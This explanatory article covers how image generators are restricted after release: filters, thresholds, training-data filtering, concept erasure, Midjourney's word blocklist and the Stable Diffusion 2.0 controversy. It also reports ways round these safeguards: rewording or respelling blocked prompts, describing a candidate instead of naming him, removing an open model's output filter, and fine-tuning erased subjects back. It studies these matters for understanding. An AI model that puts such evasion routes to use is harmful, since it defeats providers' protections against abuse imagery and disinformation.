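# How image generators are restricted after release, and how users respond

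## How an image generator is restricted after release

AI image generators make pictures from written prompts, and the companies that run them often restrict what they will draw after release. In late December 2025, Google's chatbot Gemini still drew Disney characters on request. Android Authority's *Good luck using Nano Banana to fake your Disney vacation* reported that by February 2026, Gemini answered the same requests only with a notice about "concerns from third-party content providers".

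A post-release restriction is a change a provider makes after launch to stop an image generator from depicting something it depicted before. Users mostly discover a restriction when one of their requests triggers it. They can seldom tell from the on-screen message which part of the system produced it. Quite a few parts could be responsible, and a company can change some of them in minutes but others only by training a new model.

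### From prompt to picture

The central part of the system is an image model, a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that training adjusts until the model can relate words to pictures. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trained its 2025 image model on online images and text together, so the model learned how images relate to language and to each other.

Image generators commonly turn a prompt into a picture in one of two ways. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the prompt. An autoregressive model builds the picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the prompt and the pieces already there, much as a chatbot produces text. OpenAI's older DALL·E models use diffusion. Their successor is autoregressive and is built into ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). A system card is a developer's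 published account of a model's risks, safeguards and test results.

Both kinds of model produce whatever image their training makes likely for the prompt, without first checking a list of rules. The software around the model does much of the restricting.

### The path of one request

A shop that sells sleepwear might ask a chat product for a catalogue picture of a woman in a nightgown. The request goes first to a language model, which can decline to call the image generator. The user sees this chat-model refusal as an ordinary message in the conversation, perhaps with an apology or an alternative. The tendency to refuse comes largely from the later stages of the language model's training, so changing it thoroughly requires more training, which typically takes days or weeks. A provider can also edit the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, which takes minutes. OpenAI seems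 to have moved toward written instructions for its own early screening of requests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes text classifiers that screen requests before they reach the image model, while the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes language models that do this screening with the help of specially written safety prompts.

If the language model does pass the request on, it may automatically change the wording first, which is called prompt rewriting. Much rewriting only adds detail to improve the picture, but it can also restrict what the user gets. OpenAI trained the "thinking" mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 to turn requests that would break its rules into safe ones and draw those. Our shop might get a picture of a woman in a thick dressing gown. It would see no error message, and unless the product displays the rewritten prompt, it couldn't tell whether its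 request had been restricted or misunderstood. A provider can change how prompts are rewritten as quickly as it can edit the instructions for rewriting them, unless the behaviour comes from training, as in OpenAI's thinking mode.

The prompt filter comes next. It checks the user's text and any uploaded images before the system makes a picture, and its refusals tend to be curt. On Imagen, an image model that Google offers to software developers, the error message cites "sensitive words" and suggests rephrasing. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* also lists numeric codes that identify the category the request fell into, such as sexual content, hate, violence, celebrities or children. Some categories, including vulgar language and personal information such as a home address, apply only to the prompt.

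How quickly a filter can change depends on how it works. A conventional classifier is trained on thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe, but not on the policy behind the labels, so a new rule requires new examples and retraining. A newer kind of filter takes the policy as text input each time it checks something. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an in-house tool of this kind, Safety Reasoner, which checks generated images among other things. With it, OpenAI can update its rules in live use faster than it could retrain a classifier. Safety reasoning has used up to 16% of all the computing power in some launches, but it suits OpenAI's practice, which is often to launch with stricter policies and adjust them as it learns what the real risks are. Some changes to the rules after release are therefore planned, and they can make the rules stricter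 or looser.

Even if the nightgown request passes, the image model may be unable to draw it well because its developer has restricted the weights. Developers do this either by removing kinds of images from the training set (training-data filtering, used for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022) or by training a finished model further until it loses a chosen subject or style (concept erasure). Changing the weights is slower than changing any other restriction because it requires a training run and a new release, which commonly take weeks or months. The user gets a poor picture, with a garbled body or somebody else's face, and no notice that the model was restricted.

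An output filter then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. Providers use one because an innocent prompt can produce a nude, and a description that names no one can produce a recognisable film star. At this stage, OpenAI uses a classifier for child sexual abuse material and a model that reasons about its content policies. A provider can adjust these checks as quickly as a prompt filter. When a picture is blocked, the user waits and then sees a notice, or the picture is simply missing. A developer who requests four pictures from Imagen may receive two, with no explanation for the others if the developer has switched explanations off. Google does not charge for the blocked pictures.

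Two people can also send the same prompt and get different results, because some rules depend on the account. OpenAI limits certain categories of content for users it believes are under 18, and gives the under-18 version of ChatGPT to anyone whose age it cannot estimate with confidence. Google lets only approved customers generate some depictions of children. In *Blocked from Paid Video Feature (Veo/Imagen) due to Allowlist Error 17301594*, a paying subscriber got an error in the "Child" category while trying to turn an image into a video, and concluded that the project needed to be added to Google's allowlist. A provider can change an account's permissions immediately. The user may find an option missing, get an error code or, after repeated misuse, be suspended.

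Location blocks work in much the same way, except that they depend on the user's country, which the provider infers from the network address or account details. The provider can switch one on by changing a setting, and it can take effect the same day. A candid provider displays a notice that the feature is unavailable in the region; otherwise, users have to guess. In May 2026 someone at a German branding agency found that Google's Nano Banana Pro, which had made convincing fashion photographs until the week before, now produced stylised figures with unrealistic skin. The post, *Google Nanobana Pro refuses to edit or to generate Photorealisitc Persons* (2026), suggested the European Union's AI Act as a possible cause. Using a VPN, which makes traffic appear to come from another country, made no difference. This is evidence against a simple block by network address, but the block could have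 been tied to the account, or the model could have had an ordinary fault. The pictures later improved somewhat, and nobody in the discussion identified the cause.

These layers act separately, so switching one off leaves the rest in place. In *Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (nano-banana) Safety Filtering Problem*, TKR_Josh described turning off every safety setting that Google lets developers adjust and still getting stock refusals, sometimes after the text part of the system had responded that it would make the picture.

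### Hosted services and open weights

Everything so far assumes a hosted service, a generator that runs on the provider's computers. The provider can change any layer for everyone at any time, and users cannot keep the old version. On 30 July 2026, Google announced image generation inside Google Earth, its satellite-map program. It withdrew the feature a day later because people were sharing pictures that appeared to violate its policies. Android Authority's *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (2026) quotes the company's promise of "stronger guardrails". Some hosted services let developers request a specific dated version of a model. That may keep the weights fixed, but the provider can still change the filters around them.

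Developers have much less control over models with open weights, because people download the weights and can keep running the old version on their own machines. A later restriction affects only those who adopt the new version, so a developer who wants the restriction to spread has to make that version good enough that people will put up with it. Even then, a user with modest technical skill can remove a prompt filter or output filter that comes with the download, because it is separate software. Changes to the weights are part of the model file itself, although users can train the model further and recover some of what it lost. For people who use an open-weights model through someone else's website, it is like any other hosted service.

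### False refusals and missed violations

Filters make two kinds of mistake. In a false refusal, which research papers call over-refusal, the filter blocks a request that the provider's own rules allow. In a missed violation, it lets through a picture that breaks those rules. Blocking nightgowns is a false refusal if the rules permit them, but if the provider has banned them, the filter is working correctly, even if users think the ban is unreasonable.

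Reducing one of the two mistakes tends to increase the other. A classifier gives each request or picture a score, and the system blocks those that score above a threshold set by the provider. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free moderation model that returns a score for every category along with a yes or no. Some permitted content, such as nightgowns, scores higher than some disguised pornography, so no threshold separates the two perfectly. Lowering the threshold catches more of the pornography but also blocks more of the nightgowns.

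Google lets developers choose how strictly Imagen filters requests. Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* lists three levels and warns that the most permissive, which blocks the fewest requests, may let through more objectionable content. In other systems, the provider chooses. OpenAI deliberately tuned its 2025 check on uploaded photographs to label doubtful cases as children, accepting that it would sometimes mistake a young-looking adult for a child. Few people would object to erring in that direction, though it disadvantages the adults who are misclassified.

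A better classifier can reduce both missed violations and false refusals. Moving an existing classifier's threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Adding another layer has roughly the same effect, because a request must then get past both layers. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, adding chat-model refusals to the filters reduced missed violations but increased false refusals.

The number of permitted requests a filter blocks for each violation it catches depends on how rare violations are. When they are rare, even a filter that most people would call good can block more permitted requests than violations. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, 1% of which break the rules, and its filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. The filter blocks 9,500 of the 10,000 violations and 9,900 of the 990,000 permitted requests, so about 51% of its 19,400 blocks are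 mistakes.

In general, if *b* is the share of requests that break the rules, *c* the share of those that the filter catches and *f* the share of permitted requests that it wrongly blocks, then the mistaken share of all blocks is

*f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *cb*].

When *b* is small, permitted requests outnumber violations by so much that even a tiny *f* produces as many wrongful blocks as correct ones. To limit mistakes to a tenth of all blocks in this example while still catching 95% of violations, the filter could wrongly block at most about one in 940 permitted requests.

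The next table adds a looser and a stricter threshold for the same million requests, again with invented rates.

| Threshold | Violations blocked | Missed violations | False refusals | Mistaken share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (catches 80%, wrongly blocks 0.2%) | 8,000 | 2,000 | 1,980 | 20% |
| Middle (catches 95%, wrongly blocks 1%) | 9,500 | 500 | 9,900 | 51% |
| Strict (catches 99%, wrongly blocks 5%) | 9,900 | 100 | 49,500 | 83% |

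Going from the middle setting to the strict one stops 400 more violations but causes 39,600 more false refusals, or 99 for each additional violation stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the violation. A provider might well accept that many false refusals to stop sexual images of children, but it would be silly to accept them to stop vulgar slogans on T-shirts.

By the same arithmetic, a test can understate the share of a filter's blocks that will be mistakes in ordinary use, because the mix of requests is different. If half the prompts in a test break the rules, only about 1% of the middle filter's blocks will be mistakes. OpenAI says its image tools produce more than 3 billion pictures a week, The Next Web reported. With 3 billion requests a week, the middle filter would wrongly refuse nearly 30 million.

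They would also affect some users more than others. Someone who asks for landscapes might never see one, while a lingerie retailer, whose ordinary work is close to the threshold, might see them all day.

### What prompts a restriction, and what exactly changes

Companies often restrict a generator after people abuse it, as in the Google Earth case. They also respond to complaints from rights holders. Disney sent Google a cease-and-desist letter in December 2025, and the block on Disney's characters followed within about two months. Legislators can outlaw a kind of picture, and regulators can threaten a fine. App stores can remove an app and payment firms can stop processing a company's payments, so both can influence what a generator is allowed to draw. Sometimes bad publicity alone is enough to bring about a restriction.

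Whatever the trigger, the provider can change its written policy (the published rules on what users may make) or its enforcement (the filters, thresholds and instructions that apply those rules), and it can change one without the other. Google Cloud's terms already forbid customers to infringe other people's intellectual property, so blocking a studio's characters there requires no new rule. If a company relaxes its written policy but leaves an old filter running, the filter will wrongly refuse requests that the policy now allows.

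Users can't easily tell the two apart, or tell either from a malfunction. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, someone in the lingerie and sleepwear trade described months of successful commercial use, then several days in which even a text prompt containing "nightgown" failed. The writer suspected an overly aggressive filter but allowed for a policy update. In *Critical Bug*, users of Flow, Google's video and image tool, complained that it had begun rejecting invented characters as "prominent people", mostly when they tried to make videos. The first of them guessed that a recent update had made a threshold too strict. Such posts come from people with a grievance and can't establish how common a problem is or what caused it. They are better evidence that something changed, particularly when the writer ran comparisons. In *Nano Banana Pro in Flow*, a subscriber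 reported in July 2026 that a portrait of a smiling woman on a white background went through but a portrait of a smiling woman holding a notebook did not, and no published rule about notebooks explains the difference. Another user blamed a glitch and recommended rewording the prompt.

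## Stable Diffusion 2.0 and restriction by retraining, 2022

Many Stable Diffusion users were wrong about why their pictures had changed, although it was easier for them to find out. Anyone could download the image generator's weights, and its developers published how they had trained each version.

Stability AI, which funded and distributed Stable Diffusion, released version 2.0 on 24 November 2022, three months after the first version. The same day, users complained on Reddit and Discord that the company had "nerfed" (gamers' slang for "weakened") the model. According to The Verge's *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* (2022), the new version made it harder to produce nudes, pornography, photorealistic images of celebrities, and imitations of particular artists.

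Version 2.0 still drew a picture for each of these prompts rather than refusing, but the picture was worse than before or simply different. In other respects the model had improved. It could work at a higher resolution, enlarge a finished picture fourfold and redraw a photograph while keeping its depth and layout. The losses had two separate causes, one of which was a filter.

### The filter on the training data

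Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned images from the web. LAION, the non-profit behind it, supplies a classifier that scores how likely each image is to be sexual, from 0 to 1. This score is called *p_unsafe*. For version 2.0, the developers discarded every image that scored above 0.1. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the technical description that accompanies the weights, calls this cut-off "conservative". The developers also discarded images that a second classifier rated as unattractive, then trained a new model from scratch on the rest for 1.4 million steps.

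A strict cut-off removes innocent images from training data, just as it blocks innocent prompts. A mistaken refusal affects one user once, but when a training filter wrongly discards a photograph of a swimmer or a dancer, nobody notices, and the finished model has slightly less to draw on whenever anyone asks for a human body. The LAION filter made many of these mistakes. Two weeks after the release, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) acknowledged that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Images of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes had improved.

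The filter also missed a lot. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) gave several models the same 4,703 prompts, from a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and ran a nudity detector on the results. Version 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts. Version 2.0, completely retrained on strictly filtered data, produced 417, a fall of 48%. The detector has categories for bellies and armpits, so some of the 417 images may only show people in swimming costumes.

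### The new text encoder

In an image generator, a separate network called the text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers that guide the image model. Stable Diffusion's encoder is trained beforehand and stays fixed while the image model trains. The first versions used CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on pictures and captions that it never published. Version 2.0 used OpenCLIP, which LAION had trained on public data, and Stability AI credited the change with much better image quality in *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*.

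It also changed which names the model recognised. An encoder trained on many pictures captioned with an artist's name represents that name with distinctive numbers, which the image model can learn to associate with a style. If the name was rare in the encoder's training data, its numbers are less distinctive, and the image model has difficulty linking them to the style, even when the artist's paintings are in its own training set. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, said that OpenAI's data had contained "loads of celebrities and artists" and that LAION's did not, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*.

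Users noticed the change most when they put Greg Rutkowski's name in prompts. Rutkowski is a digital artist who paints fantasy scenes, and users had been adding his name to all kinds of prompts because it reliably made the pictures look better. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the Importance of Negative Prompts for Good Results*, listed this among the tricks that no longer worked.

The technical record supports Mostaque's statement to The Verge that there had been "no specific filtering of artists". The model card describes filters for pornography and attractiveness but none for artists, and the new encoder is enough to explain why artists' names stopped working. Many people nevertheless assumed that Stability AI had removed the artists on purpose, and some press coverage encouraged them. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected* said the company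 had stripped famous modern artists' names from the image labels. Artnet News' *A Top A.I. Art Generator's Latest Version Prohibits Mimicking Work* reported that it had removed the ability to name an artist in a prompt.

When The Verge asked Mostaque whether he had made the changes to avoid lawsuits, he did not answer. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, considered that a reasonable assumption. Mostaque's stated reason was transparency. Nobody outside OpenAI knew what data CLIP had been trained on, whereas public training data would let Stability AI offer artists a way to opt out later. He could have meant this and also welcomed the legal protection.

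### Children or pornography

About the nudity filter there was no misunderstanding. Stability AI had removed sexual images deliberately, and Mostaque defended the decision on Discord: "can't have kids & nsfw in an open model". (NSFW, "not safe for work", is internet shorthand for sexual material.)

Mostaque's argument rests on the ability of image models to combine things they have never seen together, such as an astronaut and a horse. A model that has learned to draw both children and sexual acts can therefore produce sexual images of children, even if its training data contains none. Filters can't prevent this in an open model, because users can remove them. The first Stable Diffusion came with an output filter, and Gandikota and colleagues cite an August 2022 tutorial on removing it, advertised as taking five seconds. A lasting restriction therefore has to be in the weights, which means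 training the model without one of the two kinds of image. Mostaque kept the images of children, presumably because a general-purpose generator that could not draw a family would be of little use to most people.

Critics mostly replied that the choice belonged to the user. One on Reddit called the filter "censorship" and contrary to the spirit of open source. A moderator of Unstable Diffusion, a community devoted to making sexual images with the model, told The Decoder that nobody restricts what an artist's brush can draw. That comparison is a fair defense of pictures of imaginary adults, but it doesn't address Mostaque's worry that users would harm children. He complained that none of his critics could explain why anyone should publish a model that can depict both children and sexual content.

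A better objection is that the filter removed too much. A classifier that scores pictures for sexual content cannot reliably tell a Renaissance Venus or a life-drawing study from pornography, and with the cut-off at 0.1, even a low score was enough to discard a picture. Painters learn anatomy from nudes, and image models probably benefit from them too. Stability AI's admission about the missing people makes this the best supported of the complaints. But it is an objection only to the cut-off, since someone could accept all of Mostaque's argument and still want the filter set at 0.5.

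The restriction could achieve much less than Mostaque's "can't have" suggests. Version 1, which could depict both nudity and children, was already on a great many hard drives. Mostaque answered the charge of censorship by pointing out that users could train nudity back into version 2.0, but they could then also combine it with children, which he had set out to prevent. The restriction still has real benefits, because an abuser who wants to use the new model has to do some extra work, and Stability AI avoids distributing the combination itself.

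### How far version 2.1 went back

Stability AI relaxed the filter within two weeks, in version 2.1, released on 7 December 2022. The *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* gives the new cut-off as 0.98, so the filter discards only images that the classifier scores as almost certainly explicit.

The developers did not start again from scratch, however. They took the finished 2.0 models and trained them further on the larger selection of images. The card lists the steps for the two main sizes of the model:

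| Model | Steps with the cut-off at 0.1 | Steps with the cut-off at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 512 pixels | 1,400,000 | none |
| 2.1, 512 pixels | 1,400,000 | 220,000 |
| 2.0, 768 pixels | 1,690,000 | none |
| 2.1, 768 pixels | 1,745,000 | 155,000 |

So the cut-off moved nearly the whole way back, but the looser data supplied only the last 14% of the smaller model's training and the last 8% of the larger one's. The encoder stayed as it was in 2.0. (A general paragraph further down the same card still gives the cut-off as 0.1, evidently a leftover from the earlier version, and a reader who stopped there would conclude that nothing had changed.)

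Stability AI said that the new setting still removed adult content while producing fewer false positives, and that it had listened to its users. The company did not publish how the classifier's scores were distributed, so it is unclear how much nudity a cut-off of 0.98 lets through. It reported that the model was better at anatomy and hands and much better at art styles, and that many of the old prompts worked again. The encoder had not changed, so some of the artistic ability that users missed in 2.0 must have been lost for other reasons. Perhaps the filter had discarded paintings along with the pornography, or perhaps the model needed more training. The new encoder explains why Rutkowski's name in particular lost its effect, but it probably doesn't explain everything that people blamed on it.

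### Old versions and home-made ones

Users who disliked 2.0 could simply keep using 1.4 or 1.5 instead of waiting for 2.1, and people on Reddit reminded one another that the release did not affect the copies they already had. It is unclear how many kept using the older versions, since the press quoted individual users and nobody seems to have counted.

Others began modifying the new model. Mostaque compared it to a pizza base for people to add their own toppings to, and recommended DreamBooth, a fine-tuning (further training) method that teaches a model a new subject from a handful of pictures. A hobbyist with a good graphics card can add one artist or celebrity this way, but restoring everything that version 2.0 had lost is a much bigger job. A reader of The Algorithmic Bridge objected that only companies could afford it, citing NovelAI, which had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion and charged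 a subscription for the result. According to the article, users were unlikely to be able to do much about the encoder, which is expensive to retrain. Unstable Diffusion's organisers planned to raise money on Kickstarter for their own unrestricted models.

Some users learned to write prompts differently. Willison found that version 2.0 responded very well to negative prompts, which list what to leave out of the picture. One example paired the prompt "cyberpunk forest by Salvador Dali" with the negative prompt "trees, green". Stability AI adopted the idea and suggested "disfigured, ugly" and "too many fingers" as negative prompts.

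Customers of a hosted service can only reword their prompts, because they have no copy of the weights to keep or retrain. Stable Diffusion users could keep version 1.5 to go on generating images in Rutkowski's style, but they went without version 2.0's higher resolution and new editing tools.

### Erasing a subject from a finished model

Correcting a released model by filtering its training data means paying for a new training run. Gandikota and colleagues therefore proposed Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a method that removes a subject from an existing model using only the subject's name. ESD started a large literature on concept erasure.

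At each step of removing noise, a diffusion model predicts which part of the picture is noise. It can make this prediction with a prompt or without one, and the difference between the two predictions is what the prompt contributes. To make a picture of a given subject, the software ordinarily exaggerates this difference, which pushes the picture towards the prompt. ESD trains the model to go the other way. Its training target is

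*ε*′(*x*, *c*, *t*) ← *ε*(*x*, *t*) − *η*[*ε*(*x*, *c*, *t*) − *ε*(*x*, *t*)].

Here *x* is the noisy picture, *t* the current step and *c* the subject to erase. *ε* is the noise prediction of the original model, which stays frozen, and *ε*′ is that of the copy in training. The bracket is what the subject's name adds to the original model's prediction, and the number *η* sets how strongly to push against it. When someone asks for the subject, the copy should predict what the original would have predicted without any prompt, minus *η* times that addition.

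In an invented example, one number in the original model's prediction is 0.50 without a prompt and 0.60 with the prompt "Van Gogh", so the name adds 0.10. The new model's target is then 0.40 with *η* = 1 and 0.20 with *η* = 3. The more strongly the original model associates an image with the subject, the less likely the method makes that image.

To erase Van Gogh's style, the researchers start with two identical copies of Stable Diffusion and freeze one. The other copy makes a partly finished picture from the prompt "Van Gogh". The frozen copy makes two predictions for that picture, one with the name and one without. The software combines these into a target, adjusts the trainable copy slightly towards it, and repeats the process 1,000 times, using one picture each time. By comparison, training version 2.0 took 1.4 million steps with 2,048 pictures each, close to three billion in all. The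 erasure needs no paintings by Van Gogh, because the targets come from what the model has already learned about his style.

The effect of retraining depends on which weights it adjusts. Changing only the parts of the network that respond to the words of the prompt removes Van Gogh's style when a prompt names him and has little effect on other painters' styles. Changing the remaining parts also removes traces of his style from other artists' work. That broader effect is a defect when the target is a painter's style, but developers want it when removing nudity, since a prompt can lead to a nude without mentioning one.

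On the nudity prompts described above, the erased model produced 134 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for the original model and 417 for version 2.0. In a separate test with five modern artists, 13 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely a picture was to be by the same artist as five genuine works. Imitations from the original model averaged 3.21, slightly above real works by similar artists (3.16). After erasure, the average fell to 1.12. The panel was small, but a drop of that size is hard to attribute to chance.

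### What else disappears

The same paper shows early problems with the method. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, and used a classifier to check whether the models could still draw them. On average, the share of recognisable pictures fell from 78.2% to 12.6% for the erased object and from 78.2% to 63.2% for the other nine. Erasing the French horn did the most harm, cutting the share for the other objects from 75.8% to 49.4%. Erasing "church" removed the crosses but left most of the buildings. For nudity, strengthening the erasure by raising *η* from 1 to 10 increased the share erased from 83% to 92%, but the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects grew from 7% to 34%.

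Later studies looked for this damage in subjects that resemble the erased one, where it was likely to be worst. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google, tested five methods on more than 100 subjects. After ESD had erased an object such as a cat, the model's accuracy on similar objects such as tigers fell from 85.0% to 65.9%. The drop was larger for art styles, where erasing one artist reduced accuracy on artists with a similar style from 69.0% to 40.3%. A method called UCE did much less damage, leaving accuracy at 82.7% for similar objects and 61.0% for similar artists, but the erased object was still recognisable in 41.8% of pictures, compared with 24.5% for ESD.

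Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, found a larger loss over a wider range of subjects. They tested six methods on everyday objects in various colours, sizes and materials. Accuracy on the things each model was supposed to keep fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%, depending on the method. The models could often still draw specific examples of an erased category. A model that had lost "vehicle" would still draw a car, and in six of the categories tested, this sort of evasion worked more than 80% of the time. Occasionally, an attribute requested for the erased object appeared on another object instead. With "couch" erased, a request for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant.

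In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue that for many subjects, no method can both erase the subject thoroughly and preserve related ones. None of the 13 methods they compared did both, although some were designed specifically to protect other subjects. After ESD was used to erase "horse", the model could still draw donkeys, but a prompt about a jockey at a racetrack also produced a horse. STEREO, a more aggressive method, prevented this but ruined the donkeys. Across five erased subjects, indirect prompts recovered the subject only 3.5% of the time with STEREO, but the method scored 18 out of 100 for preserving related subjects. SEOT, the gentlest alternative in the comparison, scored 85 for preservation, but the erased subject reappeared 24.5% of the time.

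Their explanation is that related subjects share space inside the model. Each subject corresponds to a region of internal states, and the regions for horses and donkeys overlap. Let *κ* be the share of the erased subject's region that belongs to other subjects too, *r* the highest chance that any prompt still produces the erased subject, and *L* a measure of how sharply the pictures respond to changes in the internal states. Then the average disturbance to other subjects, *γ*, must satisfy

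*γ* ≥ *κ*(1 − *r*)/*L*.

When erasure is complete (*r* = 0), the disturbance can be zero only if the overlap is zero. Wang and colleagues estimated *κ* at 0.89 for dogs and 0.27 for castles, so for the same *L*, erasing dogs does at least about three times as much minimum damage as erasing castles. STEREO's results fit this prediction, with a preservation score of 32 when it erased castles and under 2 when it erased dogs. The proof assumes, among other things, that erasing a subject always moves the model's internal states by some minimum distance. This assumption is plausible, and they tested it, but a cleverer method might conceivably get around it.

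This is a problem for the restrictions that providers most want. Castles are easy to erase cleanly, but nobody is asking for that. A nude probably shares most of its region with other pictures of people, and a living painter's work has a lot in common with that of every contemporary of the same school.

### Erased subjects come back

Fine-tuning can restore some of a model's ability to produce what was erased, although Gandikota and colleagues presented erasure as permanent and said users could not circumvent it even with access to the weights. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, erased guns from Stable Diffusion with several methods and then fine-tuned the models on four photographs of a dog. After erasure with ESD, the success rate of attempts to generate a gun rose from 2% before the fine-tuning to 24% after it. With prompts designed to defeat the erasure, the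 rate rose from 20% to 51% in one test but fell from 47% to 24% in another, so fine-tuning does not undo erasure consistently. Results also varied with the erasure method. The rate for UCE rose only from 8% to 10%.

Guns returned in this experiment without anyone trying to restore them. People commonly use DreamBooth to train open models on a pet or a relative, so they could bring back an erased subject by accident. The researchers traced the problem to certain components of the network that fine-tuning tends to leave unchanged. Erasure that relies on changing those components seems easier to reverse, so their own method keeps them fixed and changes other parts of the network instead. It held the rate to 6% after training on the same dog photographs. They acknowledge that neither their method nor its rivals can guarantee protection against a user who deliberately retrains the model on pictures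 of guns, as Mostaque had invited users of version 2.0 to do with nudity.

None of these studies names a provider that has used concept erasure on a released product, though a company running a hosted service could have done so without telling anyone. The researchers worked mainly with Stable Diffusion versions from 2022, but Wang and colleagues found similar damage in two newer open models, SDXL and FLUX. Amara and colleagues, whose main employer sells its own image generator, concluded in 2025 that erased models were not yet ready for deployment.

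## Filters in mass-market image tools, 2023 and 2024

In 2023, image generators became features of products that millions of people already used, such as Photoshop and Microsoft's search engine, Bing. These were hosted services, so a company could restrict them without changing the model. In The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023), Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, explained that training away a model's bias, such as a tendency to sexualise women, is slow and expensive. Restricting prompts is cheap and quick, but Howe said it produces "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives".

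### Midjourney's banned words

Midjourney relied heavily on a word blocklist, the simplest kind of prompt filter. The software refuses any request whose prompt contains a listed word. A list needs no training data, and adding a word takes seconds. This suited a company whose website listed 11 employees in March 2024, when its group on the chat platform Discord had more than 19 million members.

Early in 2023, Julia Rockwell, a clinical data analyst in North Carolina, asked Midjourney for a fun picture of a placenta as a present for a friend, a cell biologist who studies the organ. Midjourney refused. Rockwell tried other terms and sent her findings to MIT Technology Review, which reported that the banned words included "fallopian tubes", "mammary glands", "sperm" and "cervix". PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023) reported that the ban was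 a temporary measure against shocking or gory pictures, and that Midjourney locked out some users for a time for typing such words. The Intercept added "abortion", "condom", "IUD" and "speculum" to the known list. Midjourney accepted "liver", "kidney" and "stethoscope". It told users which word was banned, but OpenAI's DALL·E 2 mentioned only its content policy when it refused a request for abortion pills in the style of Matisse.

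Howe didn't think the companies had set out to censor women's health. Image models tend to sexualise women because so much of the web does. Prompts about women's bodies were therefore more likely to produce pictures that broke the rules, and banning the words was the quick fix. But a blocklist can't detect why someone used a word, so it blocks the biologist making a present as well as people seeking pornography.

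A list of banned words does not block the same request in other words. After Midjourney refused "gynecological exam", Rockwell tried the British spelling, "gynaecological", and got pictures with nudity and injuries that had nothing to do with medicine. The Intercept's reporter could not use "abortion" but could use "pregnancy termination", which produced something like a horror film. Another user had made an anti-abortion picture using a metaphor, a fried egg with an embryo in the yolk, which a list of medical terms would be unlikely to catch. Midjourney could have banned each new phrase as it appeared, but this would also have blocked everyone who used the phrase innocently, including British doctors, and the model could still have drawn the same pictures for anyone who found another wording.

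David Holz, Midjourney's chief executive, told The Intercept in April 2023 that he was testing "much smarter" algorithms that wouldn't rely on banned words. A year later, though, the company was refusing requests for pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Its terms had already prohibited pictures meant to influence an election, and PetaPixel's *Midjourney ‘Close’ to Banning Trump, Biden Images for the Next Year* (2024) had reported in February that Holz was considering a complete ban on pictures of both men. In early March, a watchdog group published a test in which four image tools produced election disinformation in 41% of attempts overall, with Midjourney's rate the highest at 65%.

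By 13 March 2024, Midjourney had started blocking images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. O'Brien (2024) reports in *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms* that when Associated Press journalists asked for the two shaking hands at the beach, the first attempt brought a "Banned Prompt Detected" warning and the second an abuse alert. Days earlier, users had been able to make "joe biden eating ice cream". Some complained that Midjourney hadn't properly told them of the change. Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, discussed it at an online meeting with several hundred users, where he called it temporary but didn't spell out the new rules. His stated reason was that he didn't want to spend all his time "trying to police political speech". Refusing every picture of the two men takes much less work than judging what each one is for, but it also blocks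 harmless requests like the ice cream picture.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested Midjourney again that spring. According to its report *AI election misinformation* (2024), the tool still produced misleading pictures of Biden and Trump in 50% of attempts. The researchers sometimes made trivial changes to a blocked prompt and sometimes described a candidate's appearance instead of naming him. Across six politicians, including four Europeans, Midjourney failed 40% of the time and ChatGPT 3.3%. If the researchers ran the same number of tests on each politician, Midjourney's failure rate for the Europeans was about 35%, lower than for the two men it had promised to block. Perhaps the model had learned the Americans' faces better. The fall from 65% in the earlier test to 50% doesn't measure the block's effect, because the two tests covered different requests.

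Holz argued that determined forgers would switch to tools that people can "fine tune" on a particular person. Stable Diffusion users could already do this with DreamBooth, so the block probably did little to stop professionals, though a casual prankster might still have given up after two warnings.

### Photoshop and photographs of clothed people

The filter in Photoshop was harder to predict than a pure word list, which gives the same result for the same prompt every time. In May 2023, Adobe added Generative Fill to a test version of the program. The user selects part of a photograph and can type what should appear there, and Adobe's servers send back several options. Adobe promoted it as a way to add, extend or remove content in seconds.

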